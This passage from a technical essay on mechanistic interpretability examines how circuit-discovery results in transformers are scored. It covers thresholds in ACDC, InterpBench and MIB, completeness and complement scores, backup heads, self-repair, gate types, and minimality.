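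With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the circuits of both compiled Tracr models perfectly at any threshold above 0. With corrupted prompts it scored only 0.68 and 0.20, which Miller and colleagues traced to a reference circuit meant for zero ablation. Perfect recovery is possible because the compiler sets most of the weights to zero. Each edge carries either something the program needs or nothing, so there are no small contributions that a threshold could wrongly keep or remove. The perfect score is good evidence that the search procedure works, but it doesn't show where to set τ when contributions shrink gradually.

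Conmy and colleagues also expected useful circuits to be small. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, but they didn't expect these cases to matter much for circuit discovery. That was reasonable for the behaviours they studied. In the additive model, leaving out such large circuits would exclude every circuit that recovers more than about 65 per cent in the long-tailed case, or 10 per cent in the equal case.

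### InterpBench: more realistic models with a built-in gap

Compiled models differ a great deal from trained ones, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Of these, 85 carry out Tracr programs and one does a simplified version of IOI. During training, the researchers repeatedly resample-ablated parts of the model. If the ablated part was supposed to carry out a step of the program, the model's output had to change as the program's output would. If the part wasn't in the circuit, the output had to stay correct. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained model.

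On the 16 models used for the main evaluation, ACDC was significantly better at finding the correct edges than every alternative except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Here too, the researchers varied ACDC's threshold and measured the area under the curve.

In these models, resampling a part inside the circuit typically has a large effect, while resampling one outside it has little or none. This gap makes the benchmark usable because it establishes which edges are correct. Any threshold within the gap gives the right answer, much as any cut-off between 73 and 90 per cent does in the concentrated case. But Gupta and colleagues created the gap by training the models not to rely on anything outside the circuit, which discourages the small outside contributions that make a behaviour spread out.

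Even the gap allows some tolerance, because Gupta and colleagues count a change of less than 0.05 as no effect for programs with numerical outputs. For the other programs, they check whether the answer changes. Many parts could therefore each shift the output slightly and still count as having no effect when replaced one at a time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and contain only one circuit each, but argue that a method that fails on these models won't give faithful results on large language models either. That seems right, but success on these models is little evidence that a method will work on a behaviour without a gap.

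### Cut-offs on performance and size

The best-known cut-off on the recovered fraction comes from Hanna and colleagues, who looked for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. They set this target for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count, so 1 to 2 per cent is about 325 to 650 edges. Their six tasks were simple enough for that model, and three already had published circuits. They present the numbers as an aim, without deriving them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* later also used 0.85, on models with billions of parameters.

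Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They compared three ways of scoring edges: measuring each edge's effect directly, estimating it with edge attribution patching, and estimating it with integrated gradients. Edge attribution patching can underestimate an edge's effect because the gradient can be close to zero on the clean prompt even when fully replacing the edge's value would change the output. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

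Whether a task met the target depended partly on the method. On IOI, the scores of circuits based on measured effects quickly rose above 0.8, while those of circuits based on either estimate levelled off at about 0.6 when the search used the logit difference. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), the circuits found by plain edge attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method scored a necessary edge, from the input to the first MLP layer, too low.

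Hypernymy needed the most edges of any task. The model sees "diamonds, and other" and should name the category, such as "gems" or "gemstones". Using integrated gradients and KL divergence, Hanna and colleagues didn't find a fully faithful circuit until they included 2,000 edges, or 6 per cent of the network. At that size, plain edge attribution patching was about halfway to full faithfulness. They warn that the fully faithful circuit may score high partly because it leaves out heads that work against the task, since circuits based on measured effects didn't score as high.

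*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* chooses ACDC thresholds for Pythia models on a task that has no reference circuit. It first plots circuit size against KL divergence and considers only the circuits that no other circuit beats on both. An automatic filter then keeps those that retain at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, have a KL divergence below 0.5 and fall within the size range expected for the model. A person makes the final choice. One of the circuits selected this way contains 32.9 per cent of the edges.

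This procedure is usefully explicit, and it evidently doesn't rule out large circuits. But because it uses an expected size range, the size of the final circuit is partly an assumption. The two limits on quality are also easy to meet when a behaviour is spread out. In the equal case with independent variation, three of the 400 parts would be enough for 80 per cent accuracy without ablation noise, and 44 would be enough with it. If every part contributed exactly 0.01 on each prompt and only the two names had any probability, 23 parts would bring the KL divergence below 0.5.

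Some comparisons instead keep a fixed share of edges, such as the top 5 per cent. In GPT-2 small that is about 1,600 edges, too few for the 2,000-edge hypernymy circuit. Mueller and colleagues include 5 per cent among the ten sizes at which they measure every method in their benchmark, *MIB*, but they don't claim that a good circuit should fit within it.

| Cut-off | Value | Model and task |
|---|---|---|
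| Rise in KL divergence per edge (Conmy and colleagues) | 0.00398 and 0.0575 | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| Rise in KL divergence per edge (same paper) | 0.005 and 0.095 | four-layer attention-only model, docstrings |
| Loss of probability difference per edge (same paper) | 0.01585 | GPT-2 small, greater-than |
| Any effect above 0, with zero ablation (same paper) | 0 | two compiled Tracr models |
| Recovered fraction and share of edges (Hanna and colleagues) | at least 85%, with 1–2% of edges | GPT-2 small, six simple tasks |
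| Accuracy retained and KL divergence (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | at least 80% and below 0.5 | Pythia models, one task |
| Share of edges (Mueller and colleagues) | 5%, as one of ten sizes | four models with up to 8 billion parameters |

Most of these cut-offs come from GPT-2 small or smaller models, which doesn't by itself make them wrong for other models. But the table's values of τ for KL divergence differ by a factor of 24 within one paper on two tasks, so there is no single threshold to carry over.

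### Misjudgements that follow from a single cut-off

Under the target from Hanna and colleagues, a circuit in the additive model must recover 85 per cent with no more than 2 per cent of the parts, which is eight parts. The concentrated case passes with five. The long-tailed case needs 149 parts and the equal case 340, so both fail, even when researchers know every contribution exactly. The researchers might conclude that they had searched badly or that their account of the behaviour was wrong. For the equal case, a correct account would be "400 parts each add about 0.01", which no small circuit could demonstrate.

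Lenient measures cause the opposite mistake. Eleven parts that give the right answer on 95 per cent of prompts look like an excellent circuit, especially as they make up less than 3 per cent of the network. Researchers might study these 11 parts and publish the result as the mechanism. Their description of the parts could be accurate but leave out nearly all of what produces the full model's confidence. It would probably also fail on prompts where the model's preference is weak or where something pushes towards the wrong answer, because the omitted parts matter most there.

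High accuracy shows that the parts are sufficient, in a weak sense, to do the task. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to find some parts that could pick the right name. But the same score doesn't show that the rest of the network plays no role.

Comparing circuit sizes across tasks is just as risky, because the result depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 50 per cent, the long-tailed circuit is five times as large as the concentrated one, with 15 parts against 3. At 90 per cent, it is more than 40 times as large. The order can even reverse. If another task's logit difference of 4 comes entirely from 60 equal parts, its circuit needs 30 parts for 50 per cent and 54 for 90 per cent. The long-tailed circuit needs 15 and 208, so it is the smaller of the two at 50 per cent and the larger at 90 per cent.

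Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of unequal size when they took the smallest circuit that reached 85 per cent on each task and ran it on the other tasks, to see whether the model uses the same mechanism for both. The hypernymy circuit did fairly well at naming the country for a capital city, scoring 0.61 relative to that task's own circuit, while the capital-city circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Hanna and colleagues point out that the hypernymy circuit is much larger and so probably better able to do many tasks, which means the difference in scores may not reflect a one-sided relationship between the two mechanisms. The hypernymy circuit also had moderate scores on subject–verb agreement and gender bias. Running circuits of equal size on both tasks could separate the effect of size from that of a shared mechanism, but at least one of the circuits would then not be at 85 per cent.

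### Scoring the whole curve

Mueller and colleagues designed *MIB* so that the choice of a threshold wouldn't affect comparisons between search methods. If f(k) is the recovered fraction of a method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores, CPR and CMD, are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR is therefore the area under the size curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1.

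In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges and connect the points with straight lines. Their models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They include a model for a task only if it has at least 75 per cent accuracy on that task, so Llama 3.1 is the only model tested on arithmetic. The arithmetic task is to add or subtract numbers with up to two digits.

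In 2025, an open competition used the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for eight search methods from three teams, alongside the original ones. The following CMD scores come from test prompts that the teams couldn't see, and lower is better:

| Search method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | IOI, Gemma-2 (2B) | IOI, Llama 3.1 (8B) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 (8B) |
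|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | 0.54 |

An edge can seem to help on one sample of prompts and to harm on another, so the filtering method recalculates the scores on many resamples of the training data and drops edges whose sign keeps changing. It then fills a set proportion of the circuit with the strongest helpful edges and chooses the rest by absolute size. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may make the circuit behave more like the full model by suppressing edges with strong but inconsistent effects. For a spread-out behaviour, the filter could also remove weak but real contributors,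 because their sign will change too if the sample is small. The method did worse than plain edge attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better).

Another team combined several methods, and its strongest version had the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. A CPR well above 1 means the circuits do the task much more strongly than the full model over a large part of the size range. This couldn't happen in the additive model, where every contribution is positive. The circuits must be leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, or benefiting from the ablation itself. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1, the strongest methods have CPRs close to 1, with 0.99 for integrated gradients and 1.04 for the filtering method.

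In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested another method, RelP, on Llama 3.1. RelP changes how gradients pass through the model's non-linear functions to better estimate each edge's effect. Averaged over three runs, its CMD was the best on three tasks and second best on the other two, compared with the results in the original *MIB* paper. There was little room for improvement on IOI and arithmetic, where existing methods already scored 0.01 or less. There was more room on the other tasks, where the best original scores were 0.09 on multiple-choice questions, 0.11 on easy science questions and 0.18 on challenging ones.

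### What the areas measure, and what they hide

On this benchmark, IOI and arithmetic both look compact, because a CMD can round to 0.00 only if the curve gets close to 1 within roughly the first per cent of the edges. But these edges connect attention heads and whole MLP layers, so a circuit with very few edges can include complete MLP layers with thousands of neurons each. A low CMD therefore doesn't show how many of those neurons contribute to the behaviour.

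In the additive model, a random half of the parts recovers half the behaviour on average, however unequal the contributions are, so a random ranking would have an expected CMD of 0.5. For the combinations in the table, the measured scores for random edges are between 0.69 and 0.75. On Mueller and colleagues' grid, 0.75 is the score of a method that recovers nothing at any size up to half the network. The contributions of real edges evidently don't just add up, most likely because information has to pass through several edges in succession, and a random half of the edges keeps any particular three-edge route only one time in eight. Disturbance from ablating the other half may also contribute. The additive model describes parts that write directly to the output better than it describes edges throughout the network.

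Since the size axis is linear, most of the area comes from circuits that nobody would want to study by hand. The first 1 per cent of the edges makes up only 1 per cent of the axis. The range from 50 to 100 per cent makes up half of it, and there the curve is just a straight line between two measured points. Consider two methods with these results:

| Share of edges kept | Recovered by method A | Recovered by method B |
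|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0% | 96% |
| 5% to 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Methods A and B both have a CMD of 0.03, the same as edge attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. Method B recovers all but 4 per cent of the behaviour with a thousandth of the edges, while method A recovers nothing until it has more than 2 per cent of the edges. A is therefore useless for finding a small circuit to examine, but it recovers the last 4 per cent of the behaviour with far fewer edges than B needs.

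The areas also depend on both how good the search is and how spread out the behaviour is. Even when every contribution is known exactly, the additive model has a CMD of 0.06 in the concentrated case, 0.16 in the long-tailed case and 0.50 in the equal case, where a random ranking is as good as a perfect one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best and worst possible values are hard to know for a realistic network. Not knowing them does little harm when comparing two methods on the same model and task, which is the benchmark's purpose, because the best possible value is the same for both. The scores of 0.02 and 0.57 for IOI in Qwen-2.5, for example, must reflect a difference between the searches. Comparing areas across tasks is a problem, though. A CMD of 0.2 on science questions and 0.01 on arithmetic wouldn't prove that current methods are worse at finding circuits for science questions,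 because the behaviour itself may be more spread out.

For a spread-out behaviour, the size curve is more informative than either area, particularly when size is on a logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase in the number of edges then takes up the same width, so methods A and B look very different. The long-tailed curve is close to a straight line, while the concentrated curve still levels off after five parts.

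## Completeness: what is left when the circuit is removed

A circuit can recover all of a behaviour and still leave out part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical, separate circuits that can each do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score, because that circuit still does the task when the test ablates the other. Wang and colleagues wanted an explanation to include both, so they added completeness as a second criterion. Later papers also use "completeness" for a different test that takes much less compute.

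### Two tests with the same name

The original test removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. For a subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference and M the full model. The circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. In the example, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Nothing is left of C, so it can't do the task, but the model still has the other copy and does the task as before. The score is therefore large.

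A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways. They drew subsets at random, they removed whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, and they ran a greedy search that built K one part at a time to maximise the score. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

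Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It looks better on faithfulness alone, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simple circuit, the model did much better. The greedy search found similarly large scores for the simple and full circuits, so both failed this hardest version of the test, and it didn't show which was more complete. The worst case among millions of subsets is a severe standard, and the search has more subsets to choose from in a larger circuit.

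The second test ablates the circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does. The result is the complement score, which is 0 if none of the behaviour remains. Chen and colleagues use this test, citing earlier work which argued that too few samples of K make the original test unreliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports the complement score.

The two tests are closely related. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, the score compares the empty circuit with M without C, which is the complement score before normalisation. A circuit that is complete in the original sense must therefore do well on both faithfulness and the complement score. But a circuit can do well on both and still be incomplete, because it may fail on one of the millions of subsets in between.

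Niels and Iván, in the LessWrong post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, object that a completeness criterion that includes faithfulness adds little information about an unfaithful circuit. They imagine a model in which part A does the task alone and two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit of A and +1 gives wrong outputs and is incomplete by the original definition. Adding −1 fixes this, but oddly, so does removing +1. The complement score handles this case better. When A and +1 are ablated, −1 can't do the task, so the circuit counts as complete and only its faithfulness score is bad.

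### What the complement score adds to faithfulness

Consider the circuit and the rest of the model as two blocks that researchers can switch on or off. Let x be 1 if the circuit is on and 0 if it is off, and let y be the same for the rest. Whatever happens inside the blocks, the normalised score has the form

score = a·x + b·y + c·x·y

Normalisation makes the score 0 with both blocks off and 1 with both on, so a + b + c = 1. The circuit's recovered fraction is a and its complement score is b. It follows that

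recovered fraction + complement score = 1 − c

The two scores together therefore show one thing that neither shows alone, the interaction c between the circuit and the rest:

| How the circuit and the rest combine | Recovered fraction | Complement score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | s | 1 − s | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither works without the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

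For an additive behaviour, the complement score adds no information, since we could calculate it from the recovered fraction without running the experiment. In the earlier example of 400 equal parts, a circuit of 100 parts recovers 0.25 of the behaviour, so removing it must leave 0.75. The circuit appears very incomplete because it contains only a quarter of the contributors, so the score is not evidence of a backup mechanism.

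The original test is equally uninformative here. Removing K from both the circuit and the model subtracts the same contributions from both, so the difference between them is the same for every K. An incompleteness score that changes with K is therefore evidence against additivity. For the IOI circuit, the score is 0.46 when K is empty and up to 3.09 for the subsets from the greedy search, so the contributions of those heads are not additive.

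This reasoning requires an additive metric, such as the logit difference, and accuracy is not additive. When the 400 contributions vary independently between prompts, 11 parts are enough for 95 per cent accuracy, and the other 389 get practically every prompt right. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and the full model is 1, the two scores are 0.9 and 1.0. Their sum is 1.9, close to the 2 expected from perfect redundancy, even though the contributions to the logit difference add. The two groups are redundant in the sense that either can pick the right name, but neither replaces what the other adds to the logit difference.

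A sum near 1 doesn't prove a behaviour is additive either, because opposite effects can cancel within the interaction c. Suppose half of the score comes from a step that either block can carry out, and the other half from a step that needs both. Each block alone then recovers 0.5, as it would if they made equal, independent contributions. Effects can also cancel across prompts if the blocks are redundant on some and dependent on each other on the rest.

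The sum also does not measure interactions inside a block. If a circuit consists of two mechanisms that are redundant with each other, and the rest of the model contributes nothing, the scores are 1 and 0, which again add up to 1.

Ablation can also distort the scores by disturbing the computation that remains. Suppose either block could recover 0.8 if ablation only removed information, but disturbance from the ablated activations lowers each score by 0.3. The measured scores are then 0.5 and 0.5, and a largely redundant behaviour looks additive. The same kind of damage can push the sum of the scores for an additive behaviour below 1, so that the behaviour appears to require both blocks together. The distortion may differ between the two runs, because the complement usually contains far more parts than the circuit.

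Repeating the test with many different divisions of the network gives better evidence. An additive behaviour gives a sum of 1 for every division, while a non-additive behaviour would do so only if its non-additive effects cancelled out each time. Ablation could still disturb all the results.

### Should a complete circuit contain the backups?

Niels and Iván work through a small model in which one mechanism stands by for another. The task has two halves, A and B. Part A does the first half. Part B₁ normally does the second half and also inhibits B₂, which could do the same job. When researchers ablate B₁, the inhibition stops and B₂ takes over. The scores of the circuits, with the scores of their complements added, are:

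| Circuit | Recovered fraction | Complement score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B₁ and B₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The circuit containing A and B₁ is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing B₁ from this circuit lowers its score to 0.5, while removing it from the full model leaves the score at 1 because B₂ takes over. Only the circuit with A, B₁ and B₂ passes. The circuit containing only A shows that a sum of 1 can mislead, since B₁ and B₂, the redundant pair, are both outside the circuit.

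The second and third circuits have identical faithfulness and complement scores, even though the model normally uses A and B₁, while B₂ does nothing until someone ablates B₁. A search that ends with A and B₂ has found parts that can do the task together but never do so in normal operation.

Niels and Iván regard including backups as a design decision that one could defend or reject. One practical reason to include them is that researchers who want to remove a behaviour, or predict what a model will do after an edit, will get the wrong answer from a circuit without them. Wang and colleagues also argue that both copies in their own example take part in the model's computation, so an explanation with only one of them describes that computation incorrectly.

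This second argument doesn't apply to B₂, which is inactive in the intact model. A and B₁ fully describe an ordinary run. Requiring B₂ as well would make the circuit depend on how the model responds to damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem in *The Hydra Effect* when they ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after an ablation. They suggest that formal theories of causation may help answer this question.

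Whether B₂ belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. An account of ordinary runs can omit B₂ because it is inactive in them, but an account of interventions has to include it. Calling both accounts "the circuit" hides this difference. It would be clearer to list backups as a separate class, as Wang and colleagues do for IOI. Researchers would then have to find out whether a part is active before anything is ablated, and real backups are less clearly inactive than B₂.

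### How models compensate for ablated parts

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups in the IOI circuit by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once to make sure they had found every copy, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads changed their contributions. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the correct name, and one began to push towards it. Some heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors.

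Wang and colleagues chose eight of these heads as backup name movers, all of which belonged to no other class and had an effect of more than 2 per cent after the knockout. They describe the choice as arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the subject ("John"). The exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's performance. Even in the standard example of a compact circuit, then, the list of backups depends on where the cut-off is set in a range of effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later found that ablating heads one at a time is also an unreliable way to find the backups in IOI.

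Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which should favour networks whose parts can substitute for one another. McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute to compensation in GPT-2, but it can't be a general explanation.

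Their experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers resample-ablate the layer and let later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also damage later layers.

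To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recorded the direct effects of all later layers. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

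Only the first reaction involves a substitute. In the second, a later layer that was cancelling part of the ablated layer's output has less to cancel. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP layer removes 70 per cent of whatever arrives, leaving a net contribution of 3. If researchers ablate the attention layer, the MLP layer has nothing to remove, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. The attention layer looks mostly replaceable, but nothing has taken over its work. McGrath and colleagues found that the balance between the two reactions shifts with depth. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers removing less.

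This also complicates the sum of the two completeness terms. If the circuit is the attention layer in this example, it contributes the full 10 when the MLP layer is ablated, or 333 per cent of the normal score. The MLP layer contributes nothing without the attention layer, so the complement score is 0, which is correct because the rest of the model can't do the task. The sum is 3.3, far above 1, although there is no backup. A sum above 1 therefore suggests redundancy only if the complement score is also well above 0.

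Ablating an entire layer is a large intervention, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair has been found for many heads in the later layers of models from several families.

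The repair was incomplete and irregular. For the same head, it could be far smaller than the lost contribution on one token and larger on another. When it was larger, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects on many tokens, but these showed no clear relation to what happened when Rushing and Nanda ablated it. An average level of compensation, such as 70 per cent, therefore does not reliably predict the compensation on a particular prompt.

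They also saw repair for heads in the last layer of a model in which no attention or MLP layer comes after them. What remains is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that is left:

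change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets well over a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects. The amount depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent of tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Much of the remaining repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of earlier outputs. Only a few such neurons matter on a given prompt, and they vary between prompts.

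When many parts contribute to a behaviour, normalisation can make them fail the sum-to-one test even if their outputs are perfectly additive. If two equal halves would each recover 0.5, but shortening the stream amplifies what remains by 10 per cent in both runs, each recovers 0.55 and the sum is 1.1. Adding components could not make the circuit more complete, because the excess comes from the normalisation and not from a part the search missed.

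### Gates, and the direction of the search

Compensation is a problem for searches as well as for scores. Chen and colleagues analyse it with the AND, OR and ADDER gates introduced earlier, each defined by the edges entering one component.

Researchers can search for a circuit by noising, which starts from the clean run and replaces clean values with corrupted ones, or by denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores clean values. Noising a single edge has no effect in an OR gate, so noising reveals complete AND and ADDER gates. Denoising a single edge has no effect in an AND gate, so denoising reveals complete OR and ADDER gates. Most circuit searches use noising, and which part of an OR gate they find depends on the method. ACDC removes the first edge it tests because nothing changes, and must then keep the last one, so the order of testing determines which edge survives.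 Edge Pruning also keeps one edge, and the starting values of its mask determine which.

Edge attribution patching can miss every input to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each output 1 and the receiver computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of its inputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. With both heads on, x is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in x leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero and both heads get a score of zero.

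The gates also show how far faithfulness and the complement score can diverge. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND edge and one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest circuit with an ideal complement score contains every OR edge and one edge from each AND gate. Both circuits also need every ADDER edge. A single edge of a large AND gate can have a complement score of 0 but recover none of the behaviour by itself. A very small circuit can get a good complement score if the behaviour has a bottleneck, so researchers need to report the score together with faithfulness.

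Chen and colleagues combined both directions in ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning. They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a task of choosing a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject. For circuits of equal size, removing one found in both directions damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, as the analysis predicts. Faithfulness improved for edge attribution patching and stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning.

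Comparing the two directions also labels each edge as AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. On IOI, the labels fit the functions Wang and colleagues had described. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For instance, induction heads needed both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

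The measured shares vary too much between search methods to describe GPT-2 small itself:

| Search method | Shares of the three types of edge |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Nearly equal |
| Edge attribution patching | Significantly fewer OR edges |
| Edge Pruning | Mostly ADDER, with few AND or OR edges |

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to how the methods select edges. ACDC keeps every edge above its threshold, while the other two favour edges with large individual effects. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output across the methods and tasks, which fits the idea that circuits consist mainly of additive contributions.

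The labels also become less reliable when a behaviour is spread out. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER edges are mislabelled if one search returns many more edges than the other, so they kept the two circuits the same size. Weak contributors near the cut-off can still be mislabelled. Suppose 400 ADDER edges have equal effects, and independent measurement noise determines which 100 each search keeps. The two circuits will share about 25 edges. The method would then label about 75 edges as AND, 75 as OR and 25 as ADDER, although all of them are ADDER edges.

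Chen and colleagues checked their labels on IOI by removing one or two edges from the same receiver. Removing a second AND edge added little damage, removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. These results support the labels on average for that task. The same check would be useful on a behaviour with hundreds of weak contributors, where a false AND or OR label is more likely.

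### Removing the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for backups is to delete a circuit and search what is left. Once one branch of an OR gate is gone, a noising search can find the branch it was hiding. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* ran this test on the distinction between living agents and inanimate causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one such as "storm". The metric is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

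*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports circuits for four models, found with integrated gradients and tested only on prompt pairs where the model showed the right preference for both sentences. For each model, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, removed its edges and repeated the search. They then did the same after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges:

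| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Best score after removing the circuit | Best score after removing the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.00043 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.00018 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search found almost nothing, even though these circuits are larger than is typical for tasks such as IOI. They contain 1.74 per cent of the edges in Qwen and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models.

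The researchers note that the result doesn't exclude every form of distributed redundancy, because a backup might appear only with a different objective or different data, or might consist of a much larger, non-compact set of edges.

The last column explains much of the result. Ablating the top 20 edges, without any new search, reduced the score to between 0.014 and 0.056. Ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked edges did far less damage, leaving a score of at least 0.58 in every model. If the contributions were additive, the top 20 edges alone would recover about 95 per cent of the behaviour or more. Yet in GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit to reach 0.85 had 1,342 edges. The top 20 edges are evidently necessary but not sufficient, like some of the inputs to a large AND gate.

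One likely bottleneck is the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which was among the highest-ranked edges across the models. If information about the verb has to pass through this connection, cutting it disables every later mechanism that depends on the verb, even if those mechanisms are interchangeable. Removing the whole circuit also removes the bottleneck, so the second search can only find a backup that has a separate route from the input.

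In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers receive input from the same S-inhibition heads as the regular name movers. If researchers removed the whole circuit except for the backups, the backups would lose this input, and researchers might well miss them in a second search. Yet the backups make up for nearly all of the lost performance when only the regular name movers are removed. To find such backups, researchers have to remove one stage of a circuit at a time and leave the earlier stages intact.

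## Minimality, and different circuits that score equally well

Minimality is meant to keep unnecessary parts out of a circuit, whereas completeness is meant to ensure that no parts are missing. Minimality gives odd results even on tiny examples, although it looks like the simplest of the three criteria. It also gives researchers no basis for choosing between several very different circuits that score equally well.

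### What minimality requires

Wang and colleagues want every part of a circuit to matter to the task. Removing one part at a time would miss redundant parts, so their definition lets researchers remove other parts first. For every part v of the circuit C, there has to be some set K of other parts in C for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. This difference is the minimality score of v. For one head of a redundant pair, K is the other head. With that head gone, removing v damages the circuit, so v passes.

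A circuit can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest one. In the earlier backup example, where A does half the task and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half, Niels and Iván count three circuits as both faithful and minimal: A with B₁, A with B₂, and all three parts together.

Their example with the cancelling parts +1 and −1, in which A does the task alone, has no backup at all:

| Circuit | Score | Faithful? | Minimal? |
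|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | Yes |

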